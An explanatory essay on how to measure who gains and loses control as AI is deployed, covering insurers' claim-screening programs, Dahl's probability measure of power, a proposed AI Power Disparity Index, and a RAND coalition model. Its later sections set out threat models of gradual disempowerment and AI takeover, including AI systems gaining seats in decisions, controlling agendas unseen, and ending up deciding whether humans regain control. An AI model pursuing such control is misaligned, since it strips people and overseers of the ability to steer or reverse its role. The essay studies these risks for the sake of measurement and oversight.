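# Measuring who gains and who loses control as AI is deployed

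## What counts as gaining or losing control

When a company, government department or army hands part of its work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it often shifts power as well as saving labour. Some people can now decide things they could not decide before, while others lose a chance to refuse, object or get a hearing. Researchers in computer science, economics, law and political science have begun to measure these shifts. They count AI chips, measure market shares, read government registers of algorithms, and follow appeals and political donations. They sometimes combine several quantities into one score, as a proposed AI Power Disparity Index does for firms, governments, universities and the public. Each quantity is an indicator, meaning something observable that stands for something nobody can observe directly. How good an indicator is depends on what it should stand for, and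 political scientists were arguing about what power is long before anyone applied the word to AI.

### One insurer's screening program

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review claims for payment. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, citing ProPublica's reporting that PxDx had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months (Bloomberg Government, *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*). They also alleged that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each review (Swift, 2025, *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use*). On those figures, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

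If the allegations are right, several parties gained or lost something:

- Cigna's managers gained the ability to refuse claims in bulk, at almost no cost per refusal.
- Cigna's doctors kept the formal right to decide. The judge let part of the suit go ahead because Cigna's own rules require a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In 1.2 seconds, though, a doctor has no practical chance to disagree with a program.
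- Patients lost a reader whom their medical files might have persuaded. Their own physicians lost influence too, since nobody at the insurer was reading what they had written.
- Patients also lost some of their ability to object to the method. The judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of the named plaintiffs had no standing (no legal right to sue) over PxDx in particular, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts. A person who cannot show that the program handled her claim cannot easily complain about the program.

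Georgetown Law's docket for *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* ends with a joint stipulation on 12 August 2026 and an order of dismissal the next day.

None of the formal decision rights (to propose, decide, veto, override or appeal) moved, so anyone who measured power by reading Cigna's rulebook would have recorded no change.

### Power as a difference in probabilities

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation between people. One person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route does have some power over the drivers.

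Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let w be something A does and x a response from B. The amount of A's power, M, is then

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w).

Dahl illustrated his measure of power, M, with a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the chance rises to 99 in 100 when his professor threatens to fail him, M is 0.98. If a polite request leaves it at 1 in 100, M is zero. M can also be negative, as when a boy who meant to stay at home goes swimming because his father asked him to mow the lawn. Dahl's measure ignores what the person exerting power intended. For AI cases, it is more useful to define *power over* slightly more narrowly, as the ability of one actor to change what another does in the direction the first wants.

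Measuring how much control patients lost means subtracting from the 300,000 Cigna denials the number of those claims that Cigna would have refused if doctors had read the files. Only re-reading the files could establish that number. If it were 290,000, the program would have mostly saved Cigna money. If it were 100,000, the program would have taken a great deal of power away from patients.

Dahl also distinguished the *base* of power (the resources an actor can draw on) from the *means* (the threats, promises or other acts by which the actor uses them) and from the responses that follow. He called the base inert, meaning that a resource has no effect on anyone until somebody exploits it. What a given statistic can show depends on whether it measures a resource, its use or its effect.

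UnitedHealth, another insurer, paid over $1 billion in 2020 for the company behind nH Predict, a tool that projects how long a patient will need rehabilitation. The tool is the resource, and UnitedHealth's ownership of it is public. The news outlet STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. That would be the use, and the effect would be the days of care that patients lost because of it. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions, and a court had to order it in March 2026 to give internal documents to the plaintiffs, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Outsiders can usually see resources, but they often have to fight for evidence of use, and measuring the effect requires a comparison that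 may not exist anywhere.

Dahl also thought that no valid method combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale of power. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought the question of which of them had more power had no answer. A composite index has to combine things of this sort, so its makers have to choose the weights themselves.

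### Agendas and wants

Dahl's later study of New Haven set off a long quarrel, which Baldwin retells in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, credited influence to the people who got proposals adopted, and found that different people had the most influence in each field. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses every proposal that never comes up. People with power can keep a grievance off the agenda, and then there is no decision to study. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that power can also shape what people want, so that they never form the grievance. Winning open disputes, controlling the agenda and shaping wants became known as the three "faces" of power.

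Baldwin thinks that Dahl's 1957 definition already covers power over agendas and over what people want, as Lukes later conceded, and that the critics were really attacking one of the six ways the New Haven book measured power. That seems right, and it makes the episode more useful here, because a broad definition of power did not prevent a narrow measurement of it.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems. A patient who does not know that a program screened her claim will not complain about the program, so complaint statistics cannot distinguish her from a satisfied customer. If a chatbot gradually changes what its users believe, they may report no conflict with it. Few objections may mean that people are content, never found out, or gave up.

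Silence does not prove domination. Lukes discussed a study of steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air, and he treated their acquiescence as a case of power working against their interests. His reading assumed that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. Baldwin objects that the conclusion depends entirely on this assumption, since workers who had weighed the air against their wages might have knowingly accepted the pollution. To measure this kind of power, a researcher needs evidence of what people would want if they were better informed or had other options.

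### Why control is not a fixed quantity

Control is wider than power over someone. It is the ability to steer an outcome, including by stopping or reversing it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry after an excellent harvest. On their account an actor needs four things to be in control:

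- the ability to set goals and change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- parts or subordinates whose goals agree well enough with the whole.

An insurance manager who can switch the screening program on and off but cannot tell which of its refusals were mistakes has only partial control over it, however much power he has over patients.

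If control were zero-sum, with every gain matched by an equal loss elsewhere, measurement would be fairly easy because one could infer the winners from the losers. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read (2011) argues that this assumption is very old and mostly unexamined. Dahl's definition does not require B to be worse off when A succeeds. Read argues that the definition became zero-sum when researchers applied it to contests that one side had to lose.

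Some evidence from workplaces suggests that several groups can gain control together. Arnold Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, described an experiment in which about 200 clerks took over decisions on work assignments, holidays, breaks and overtime from their superiors. The clerks became more satisfied with their degree of control and with their supervisors, but less satisfied with what they had accomplished by the end of the day. The experiment recorded the clerks' attitudes but not what their superiors could still get done, so it cannot show that nobody lost control. Tannenbaum also reports a comparison of two power stations, which is closer to the subject of AI because one was newly automated. Workers there said they exercised more control and had significant influence on their supervisors, but they also felt tense and "jumpy" more often. With only two plants and a questionnaire,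 this is weak evidence against the assumption that automation takes control away from the people who work with it.

Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself. If an insurer's programs became so tangled that no patient, doctor or manager could explain why a claim fails or get the result changed, all of them would have lost control over that outcome and nobody would have gained it. Whether control is gained or lost also depends on whose control is measured and at what level. A claims reviewer may lose her say over single cases while her employer gains more control over total spending.

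### Two groups that want measures

Two groups of researchers, with rather different worries, want to measure who gains and loses control. The first studies injustice in the AI systems that people already live with. In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri urged her colleagues to ask how AI shifts power instead of asking whether it is good or fair. In the Cigna case, an auditor might find that PxDx refused men and women, or rich and poor, at identical rates and call it fair, but that audit would miss the 100 hours.

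People in this tradition care about contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Some want more. *Position* (2025), which argues for a collective "right to AI", contrasts individual rights to an explanation or a challenge with a public role in shaping what AI systems are for and how their makers use data. A count of successful appeals is evidence about the individual rights but not the public role.

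The second group wants early warning of catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In their view, both reasons weaken as AI replaces human participation. Lost influence over one system then reduces human influence over others, for instance when companies use their growing wealth to influence law and opinion.

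By Dahl's measure, a union's power over an employer (M) is the chance that the employer gives way if the workers strike, minus the chance that it gives way if they do not. If software can do the work, the two chances converge and M falls towards zero, even if no one has given the workers an order. Kulveit and colleagues see a precedent in states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

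They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence over what the economy and the state do, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could go unnoticed when growth figures are good, so they propose other things to track. The right-hand column below sorts their proposals by Dahl's distinction.

| System | What Kulveit and colleagues propose to track | What it mainly records |
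|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category apart from labour and capital; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Resources |
| Economy | The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the scale of AI spending without supervision | Use |
| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that comes from AI; the number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems | Use |
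| Culture | Tests of how well models can move people emotionally, persuade them or invent ideologies | Resources (a capability) |
| Culture | Monitoring of the influence that deployed systems have on their users | Effect |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces | Use |
| Politics | How far traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | Effect |
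| Links between systems | Early signs of feedback loops; the part AI plays in lobbying and financial regulation | Use |

The two rows on effects come closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but the researchers give no method for calculating either. They list as open questions where the tipping points lie and how to tell whether AI is helpfully augmenting people or displacing their influence.

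Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, worry about a different outcome, in which a few people gain control. Their definition of extreme concentration requires three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to *acquire* power, for example through exclusive access to the best models or chips. That actor or group must use it to *disempower* a majority of people politically, economically, by force or by control of information. The disempowerment must also become *entrenched*, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They suggest entrenchment could happen if leaders no longer need loyal officials, if people's work and cooperation no longer give them leverage, or if societies cannot function without the system.

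This demanding definition makes it clear that a figure for one company's share of AI chips is evidence about acquisition but provides little evidence about disempowerment or entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs also define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even over resistance, which is broader than Dahl's definition. An actor who doesn't need other people has power in this sense without getting anyone to do anything.

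### The objection that adoption is not disempowerment

Many proposed indicators go up when people use more AI. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such indicators do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, everybody could have AI write all their code without anybody losing anything important.

This is an objection about validity, the degree to which an indicator moves with the thing it stands for and not with something else. Dahl ran into the same problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions matched their votes between 1946 and 1954. He noticed that a senator with no influence who guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would rank at the top. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon, and an AI system can be one too. If officials accept a program's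 recommendation 98 times in 100, the program may in practice be making the decisions, or it may have learned to recommend what the officials were going to do anyway.

A programmer who uses AI for all her code has an adoption figure of 100% whether she has gained or lost control. She may now set more ambitious goals than before and reach them, which would be a gain in the full sense used by Chin and colleagues. Or she may now be approving work she cannot judge.

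The post suggests some evidence that could tell the two apart. Researchers can interview people and ask whether they are able to predict what the system will do, since an artist who realises a particular vision is in a different position from one who picks among whatever the machine produces. They can also test for rubber-stamping by planting cases that a human overseer ought to flag, such as faults in the AI's code in the programmer's case, and counting how many get through. A reply beneath the post adds that such tests favour failures that are easy to stage, and miss overseers who see the problem but stay quiet because they fear liability or because their institution is slow to act.

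If workers say in interviews that they have too little control, that doesn't show that AI tools reduced it, unless researchers also asked the same people before the tools arrived. Decades before modern AI, workers in 98% of the organisations in the surveys that Tannenbaum describes already thought that workers had less control than they should.

### Three questions to put to a measure

These difficulties suggest three questions for anyone who reads a statistic about AI and power.

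1. Who gains and who loses? The answer should name both, and say over which decisions. Because control is not zero-sum, evidence that workers or patients lost some does not identify a winner, and a firm's gain does not establish that the public lost.

2. Does it measure a resource or an effect? Chips, money and access to models are resources, and most published figures describe them. Figures on use come nearer to power. A claim about an effect needs the other half of Dahl's subtraction, some estimate of what people would have done, or received, without the AI system.

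3. Can anyone reverse the shift? It matters who could do it, how quickly and at what cost. The programmer who can still work without the tool, or change supplier, stands differently from one who cannot. Cigna could presumably have switched PxDx off in an afternoon, while a patient who went without treatment in the meantime cannot get those months back even if the insurer later pays. A reversal of one decision is also weak evidence about the system behind it: a patient may win her appeal and leave the program running exactly as before.

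## A proposed index of power between firms, governments, universities and the public

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a regular measure of how AI changes power between technology companies, governments, universities and the public. They share Dahl's view that power is a relation between two parties, so they see no point in a single figure for a company's total power over everyone else. They describe A's power over B as a vector with six entries: (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B).

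The index is still only a design, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published scores for it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends ten steps, and Kim and colleagues have completed the first, a theoretical framework. The remaining steps are to choose the data, fill gaps, check how the indicators relate to each other, put them on a common scale, weight and combine them, test how far the result depends on those choices, trace the scores back to the data, compare them with other measures, and present them.

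### The six entries, for a company and a university

In this example, A is a technology company and B is a university. Kim and colleagues leave the choice of data to a later stage, so the last column lists only data that might be suitable.

| Entry | What it describes | In this relation | Possible data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A could use | Money, data, AI chips, advanced models, expertise | Chips available to each side; research budgets |
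| Means | How A uses them | Hiring professors, funding research, giving access to models | Professors' moves to industry; grant contracts; access agreements |
| Scope | What A can affect in B's behaviour | Research topics, publications, teaching | Subjects of funded papers; course lists |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each response | The change in the chance that a laboratory takes up a topic | Funded laboratories compared with similar ones that applied and failed |
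| Cost to A | What the attempt costs A | The price of grants and computing credits | Company spending on universities |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to go along or to refuse | Abandoned projects, or lost funding | Share of the research budget at risk; price of replacement computing |

The bases of power are the easiest entry to fill in. Stead and Hobbs, for example, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Degree is the hardest, because it requires Dahl's comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A company is likely to fund people who already wanted to study the topics it favours, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded laboratories would exaggerate its power.

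Kim and colleagues define the cost to B inconsistently. Their text describes it as the cost of complying with A, but the caption to their diagram describes it as the cost of refusing. These two costs can have opposite effects on A's power. If a university has no other source of chips, its cost of refusing a company is high, which gives the company power. If complying would mean dropping a project that its professors care about, the university has a reason to resist. Anyone who fills in this entry needs to know which cost to record.

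The index needs a separate vector for universities' power over companies. Universities train the researchers whom companies hire, and they influence peer review and scientific priorities. The degree of this power depends on how much companies adopt what universities teach and study.

### Four groups and twelve relations

Kim and colleagues start with four groups:

- academia, meaning scholars in fields from computer science to ethics;
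- civil society, which covers the public at large, interest groups, marginalised communities and non-governmental organisations;
- the technology sector, from large corporations to start-ups;
- government, national and local.

Each of the four groups has some power over the other three, which makes 12 relations. With six entries for each relation, the index has 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index might split the technology sector into ten actors. That would make 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries, many of which would need several indicators.

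The proposed index would have three outputs: a profile of each actor's power over all the others, a set of scores for each pair of actors, and a written report explaining the scores. The proposal does not aim to eliminate every disparity. A government should have more power than a company to make regulations, for instance, so readers would still have to decide which gaps are bad.

Kim and colleagues already think that the technology sector is gaining power relative to the other groups. They cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment in AI and the wide availability of capable models. These are all changes in resources, and Kim and colleagues themselves list reducing power to resources among the common mistakes in measuring it. Cheaper hardware and widely available models also help universities, not only companies. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence doesn't establish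 it.

### Letting experts choose the indicators

A panel would make most of the remaining choices. Kim and colleagues recommend a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers before each new round. They prefer it to open discussion because the panel is meant to measure power. In a meeting, the representative of a small charity might keep quiet in front of professors and technology executives who have power over her.

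The procedure would begin with an open round on whether the index makes sense. The facilitators would then ask which groups to include, which indicators suit each group, where the data could come from, what to do about gaps, and who should publish the results. After each round they would report how much support each idea had, and they would continue until the answers stopped changing. They would then draft the index and send it to the participants for comment. Kim and colleagues also mention focus groups, which would give up the anonymity that made the Delphi method attractive.

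*Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) uses separate questionnaires for academia, civil society, business and government, and is meant to help design indicators of control.

A much larger Delphi study gives some idea of what a panel can agree on. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. Participants saw charts of the earlier ratings and other people's anonymous reasons. For questions about who was vulnerable and who was responsible, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% exactly on it.

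The experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor-and-risk pairs whose median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". This is discouraging for an index of gradual shifts, because many of those shifts would occur in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreements about responsibility were largely about values, so more data would not resolve them. Disagreements about the weights in a power index would probably also be largely about values.

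Who sits on the panel therefore matters a lot. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Kim and colleagues would first recruit the organisers' own contacts, then ask them to suggest others. They expect this to produce a rather like-minded group, so they want a second round of recruitment to correct this.

### How the arithmetic can change the winner

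Even with agreed indicators, which of two actors ranks higher can depend on how the index-makers combine the indicators. The table below uses invented numbers for the influence of a company, a ministry and a charity on one university. The two indicators are the number of AI chips each lends to the university's researchers and the number of seats each holds on the university's research board.

| | Chips lent | Board seats | Share of the highest value, equal weights | Min–max, equal weights | Min–max, chips count double |
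|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1,000 | 5 | **0.75** | 0.58 | **0.72** |
| Ministry | 400 | 10 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| Charity | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Chips and seats have different units, so the index-makers must first normalise them, which means putting them on a common scale. They could divide each value by the highest one. The company's five seats then count as 5/10, or 0.5. They could also use the min–max method, which the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes as a common choice. It subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range:

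score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

This method scores the company's seats at (5 − 4)/(10 − 4), or only 0.17, and the ministry overtakes the company. The change is due to the charity's seats. If the charity had none, the two methods would give identical scores, even though the company and the ministry would be the same as before. With this method, the company moves back in front if the index-makers decide that chips matter twice as much as seats.

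The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weights are also a choice. If an index had ten indicators for the bases of power (resources) and one for its degree, equal weights would give resources ten-elevenths of the total weight. This could easily happen because data on resources are much easier to find.

The handbook also warns against combining inputs and outputs in the same index. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products, although only the products show how well a country innovates. In the power index, bases are inputs and degree is an output. If the index-makers add them together, they count a company's chips twice, first as a resource and again through whatever the company achieves with them. It would be better to keep the entries for bases and degree separate, as the pairwise scores allow.

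An average lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. Suppose the public scores 0.9 for access to AI tools and 0.1 for the ability to challenge AI decisions. The average is 0.5, the same as for a public that scores 0.5 on both, even though free access to a chatbot does not help a patient who cannot get a refused claim reconsidered. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, would be 0.3. It penalises the imbalance but still lets one score partly make up for the other.

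Missing data are also a problem, because powerful actors can often choose what to disclose. Statisticians call such data "not missing at random". The handbook gives the example of rich households being less likely to report their income, and says that no statistical test can detect the pattern. Filling a secretive company's gaps with its industry's average might make the company look weaker than it is.

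*Measuring What Matters* (2025) offers a better solution in its AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI producers on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability and already has pilot results. The index gives a lower-bound score, a score based only on known items, and the share of items for which evidence exists. For example, a company that demonstrably followed four of ten good practices, did not follow two and revealed nothing about the other four (invented numbers again) would get a lower bound of 40%, a score of 67% on the known items and coverage of 60%. A power index could treat missing evidence in much the same way, but for measures of a company's power, the lower bound would make the company look better, because a lower score would mean less power.

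### Whether an index is worth having

Kim and colleagues argue that democracies depend on institutions that spread power, and so should monitor whether AI is concentrating it. They base their proposed index on V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that uses expert judgement to track how democratic each country is over time. V-Dem shows that researchers can build a regular series on a contested concept from expert ratings. But its experts mostly judge one country at a time, while a power index requires a judgement about every pair of actors.

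Kim and colleagues also argue that an index attracts attention that separate statistics do not. They credit the United Nations' Human Development Index with broadening economic policy debates from growth to health and education. They also mention the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. Developers on average became more open after it was introduced. This precedent is closer to the subject but may be too encouraging, because a company can raise its transparency score by publishing documents but would have to give up some of its power to lower a power score.

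The main argument against such an index comes from David Baldwin, who thinks that power has no common currency. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), he observes that the owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot trade that ability for the leadership of the developing world. Gross domestic product can add apples to haircuts because both have prices, but there are no prices for adding hired professors to regulations.

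Besides the lack of an exchange rate, Baldwin objects that what counts as a resource depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. He compares failed predictions about power to the case of a player with "a great bridge hand" who turns out to be playing poker. A resource can even be a liability, as nuclear weapons would be for a mayoral candidate who threatened voters with them. Similarly, a technology company's size helps it hire researchers but may also attract scrutiny from a competition authority. An index-maker has to decide in advance whether a higher value of an indicator means more power, but for size the answer depends on whether the company is dealing with researchers or regulators.

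The Human Development Index also has no prices for health and schooling, and people still find it useful. Its direction is at least clear, because longer lives and more schooling are good for a country in nearly every context. Baldwin grants that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats are useful in most situations, which would allow a rough ranking of resources. His objection has little force against a score for one company's influence on one university's choice of research topics, since that score specifies the actors and the behaviour, but it is a strong objection to adding such scores into an overall profile. Kim and colleagues cite Baldwin and accept that their entries may not be comparable, but they leave open the option of adding them.

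Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*, argues that an objective measure of power is impossible, partly because power can rest on legitimacy. He suggests that the most powerful police force may be the one that never needs to shoot, so a count of guns would misjudge it. The power index would similarly miss a company's power over professors who avoid criticising it because they hope for a grant, since the company has not used any means that a researcher could record. Kim and colleagues deliberately limit the index to power that somebody exercises over others, and would have to extend it to cover such cases.

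Guzzini nevertheless thinks that measures of power have political effects if people agree on them. When people call an actor powerful, they are asking it to justify what it did and what it failed to do. Kim and colleagues similarly want the index to help hold powerful actors to account. Companies and governments, some of which would have seats on the panel, therefore have a reason to fight over the indicators.

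### Separate series on one page

People who distrust composite scores can publish the indicators side by side without combining them. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by worry about gradual disempowerment, does this. It collects metrics of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with recent news.

A dashboard of this kind does not need an exchange rate between things such as jobs and friendships, and one flawed series does not distort the others. Choosing what to show is still a value judgement, since an indicator left out has a weight of zero. Readers may also combine the series in their heads, with weights that nobody can inspect. For an early attempt, a dashboard seems better than a single score, because a reader who disputes one series can ignore it and keep the rest.

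The index also differs from the website in counting only human groups as possible winners, whereas *Tracking AI Influence* follows the influence of AI systems. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) falls between the two, treating AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and people. The choice matters because companies, governments, universities and the public could all become less able to steer events while the gaps between them stayed the same, and an index of disparities would then show no change.

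### Who and what the design leaves out

The Cigna case would be hard to place in the four groups. An insurer is not a technology company, a government or a university, and it would be odd to count it as civil society alongside its own patients. The same is true of hospitals, banks and employers that buy AI systems and use them on other people. Saeri and colleagues use seven types of actor, with separate types for organisations that deploy AI, people who use it, and people who are affected by it but don't use it. Even these types were too broad in places. Infrastructure providers, for example, included suppliers of both data and computing power, and the experts pointed out that the two differ in vulnerability and responsibility.

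"Civil society" is the broadest of the four groups, and it contains the people with the most to lose. If a well-funded campaign group wins a lawsuit against an AI company, civil society's score might rise even if poorer patients lost every appeal that year. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of the groups is uniform and leave the final list to the experts, but their example of a finer division splits up the technology sector, not the public. An index meant to detect injustice needs at least separate entries for the people subject to automated decisions, broken down by income, disability or whatever else matters in the case. It also needs to cover relations within groups, such as those between a technology company's managers and its staff.

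None of the six entries shows whether anyone could reverse a shift in power. The cost to B of refusing comes closest, since refusal is expensive for a university that has sold its computers and let its technicians go. But the same cost today could come from a contract that ends in two years or from a loss of skills that would take ten years to rebuild. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues described the centralisation of power as self-reinforcing and hard to reverse by technical means alone. On average, the panel put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% without further measures and 11% with pragmatic ones. The definition of catastrophe included both more than a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in.

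A seventh entry could record how much time and money B would need to return to its earlier position, and whether A could prevent that return. For a university, the time and money could be roughly estimated from the length of its contracts, the number of technicians it still employs and the waiting time for new chips.

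## Counting the groups that can settle a decision

The AI Power Disparity Index would need data on dozens of resources and relations to produce a score. A narrower method is to take one decision at a time and list the groups that could settle it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose metrics of this kind in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Unlike the index, its model includes AI systems among the possible decision-makers, so it can represent every human group losing control at once.

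### A committee of five

Suppose five people on a hospital committee vote by majority on whether to fund each new treatment. A group of members is a *decisive coalition* if its agreement is enough to get a treatment funded. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so this committee has ten. Groups of four or five are also decisive, but they aren't minimal because they would still have a majority after losing a member.

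Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics, which come out as follows for the committee:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions: 16 of the 32 possible groups are decisive, and each person belongs to 11 of the 16;
- the size of the minimal coalitions, which is three;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, which are all human.

They also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. Under *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in the decision. Under *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. Under *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. The table applies each pathway to the committee, and the last row adds a possible remedy for agenda control.

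| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Composition | Decisive groups without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | All human | 16 of 16 |
| Disenfranchisement: the hospital abolishes two seats | 3 | 2 | All human | 4 of 4 |
| Enfranchisement: AI agents take over two seats | 10 | 3 | 1 all human, 6 with one AI agent, 3 with two | 1 of 16 |
| Agenda control: five people vote, but only on treatments that an AI system puts forward | 10 | 4 | All contain the AI system and three people | 0 of 16 |
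| The same, but any four people can fund a treatment without the AI system | 15 | 4 | 10 contain the AI system, 5 are all human | 6 of 22 |

When the AI system controls the agenda, all five people still have their votes, but they can't fund anything it keeps off the list, even if they all agree. With AI agents in two of the five seats, the three remaining people can still fund a treatment by themselves.

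The last column is a better guide to this difference than two of the other metrics, because it shows whether people could act without the AI. Those two metrics are misleading here. The minimal coalitions grow from three members to four under agenda control, which makes power look more widely shared. People also make up 75% of the average minimal coalition under agenda control, but only 60% when AI agents hold two seats.

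This matters for one of Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations, that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. A minimum of two people would rule out the three coalitions in which one person sides with both AI agents. But the committee with the AI gatekeeper would meet even a minimum of three. It would fail a requirement that some all-human group be able to settle the matter. The bypass in the last row would satisfy that requirement.

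The bypass helps only if people know what the system left out. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because people would not know about the excluded options. Bachrach and Baratz made this objection to Dahl's study of New Haven, and it is now in a form that researchers can count. They would still need to find the gatekeeper and inspect what it rejected. If it cuts 200 applications to ten, the coalitions would be the same whether those ten are the most promising or all come from one manufacturer.

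The count also depends on whether a group is trying to pass a proposal or block it. The gatekeeper can block funding for a treatment without any other votes, although it cannot approve funding alone. People need three votes to block funding. A complete count would list the groups that can block a proposal as well as those that can pass it.

### The end state and Arrow's dictator

In the model, the end state of eroding agency is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux associate this state with irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far a decision process is from it. If the coalition consisted entirely of AI systems, it would also decide whether people ever regained a role in the decisions.

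Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover control: the AI systems would have to hand it back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Only the first follows from the structure of the coalitions. The other two could make a shift hard to reverse long before the end state. A hospital committee whose members have forgotten how to assess a treatment depends on its AI adviser even if all ten minimal coalitions are human. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend separately checking whether an organisation still has the expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures to reverse course. The hospital could, for example, have its committee assess a batch of treatments without AI once a year.

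A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous to convict or acquit has only one, which is all twelve jurors. Distinguishing the jury from a takeover requires checking who is in the coalition.

The end state resembles the dictatorship in Arrow's theorem, a result in social choice theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied procedures that turn people's preferences into a collective ranking of alternatives. He required a procedure to accept any set of preferences, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of alternatives without regard to the others. He proved that when there are at least three alternatives, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions. A common proof starts with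 a decisive coalition, shows that a smaller part of it must also be decisive, and repeats this step until one person is left.

That shrinking is a step in a logical argument, not something that happens to a committee over the years. *Connecting Arrow's Possibility Theorem with Public Choice Theory* (1999) argues that the decision processes political economists study all break at least one of Arrow's conditions, and so don't need a dictator to be stable. Arrow's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that AI will push institutions towards the end state. Whether AI does so depends on how much the institutions delegate.

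### How much power each member has

Game theorists have long had ways to score each member from a list of coalitions. The Banzhaf index, invented by Lionel Penrose in 1946 and named after John Banzhaf, counts the decisive groups that would fail without a given member. The member's score is its share of all such cases. The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, assumes that members join a coalition one by one, and scores each member by the share of possible orders in which it tips the group into a majority.

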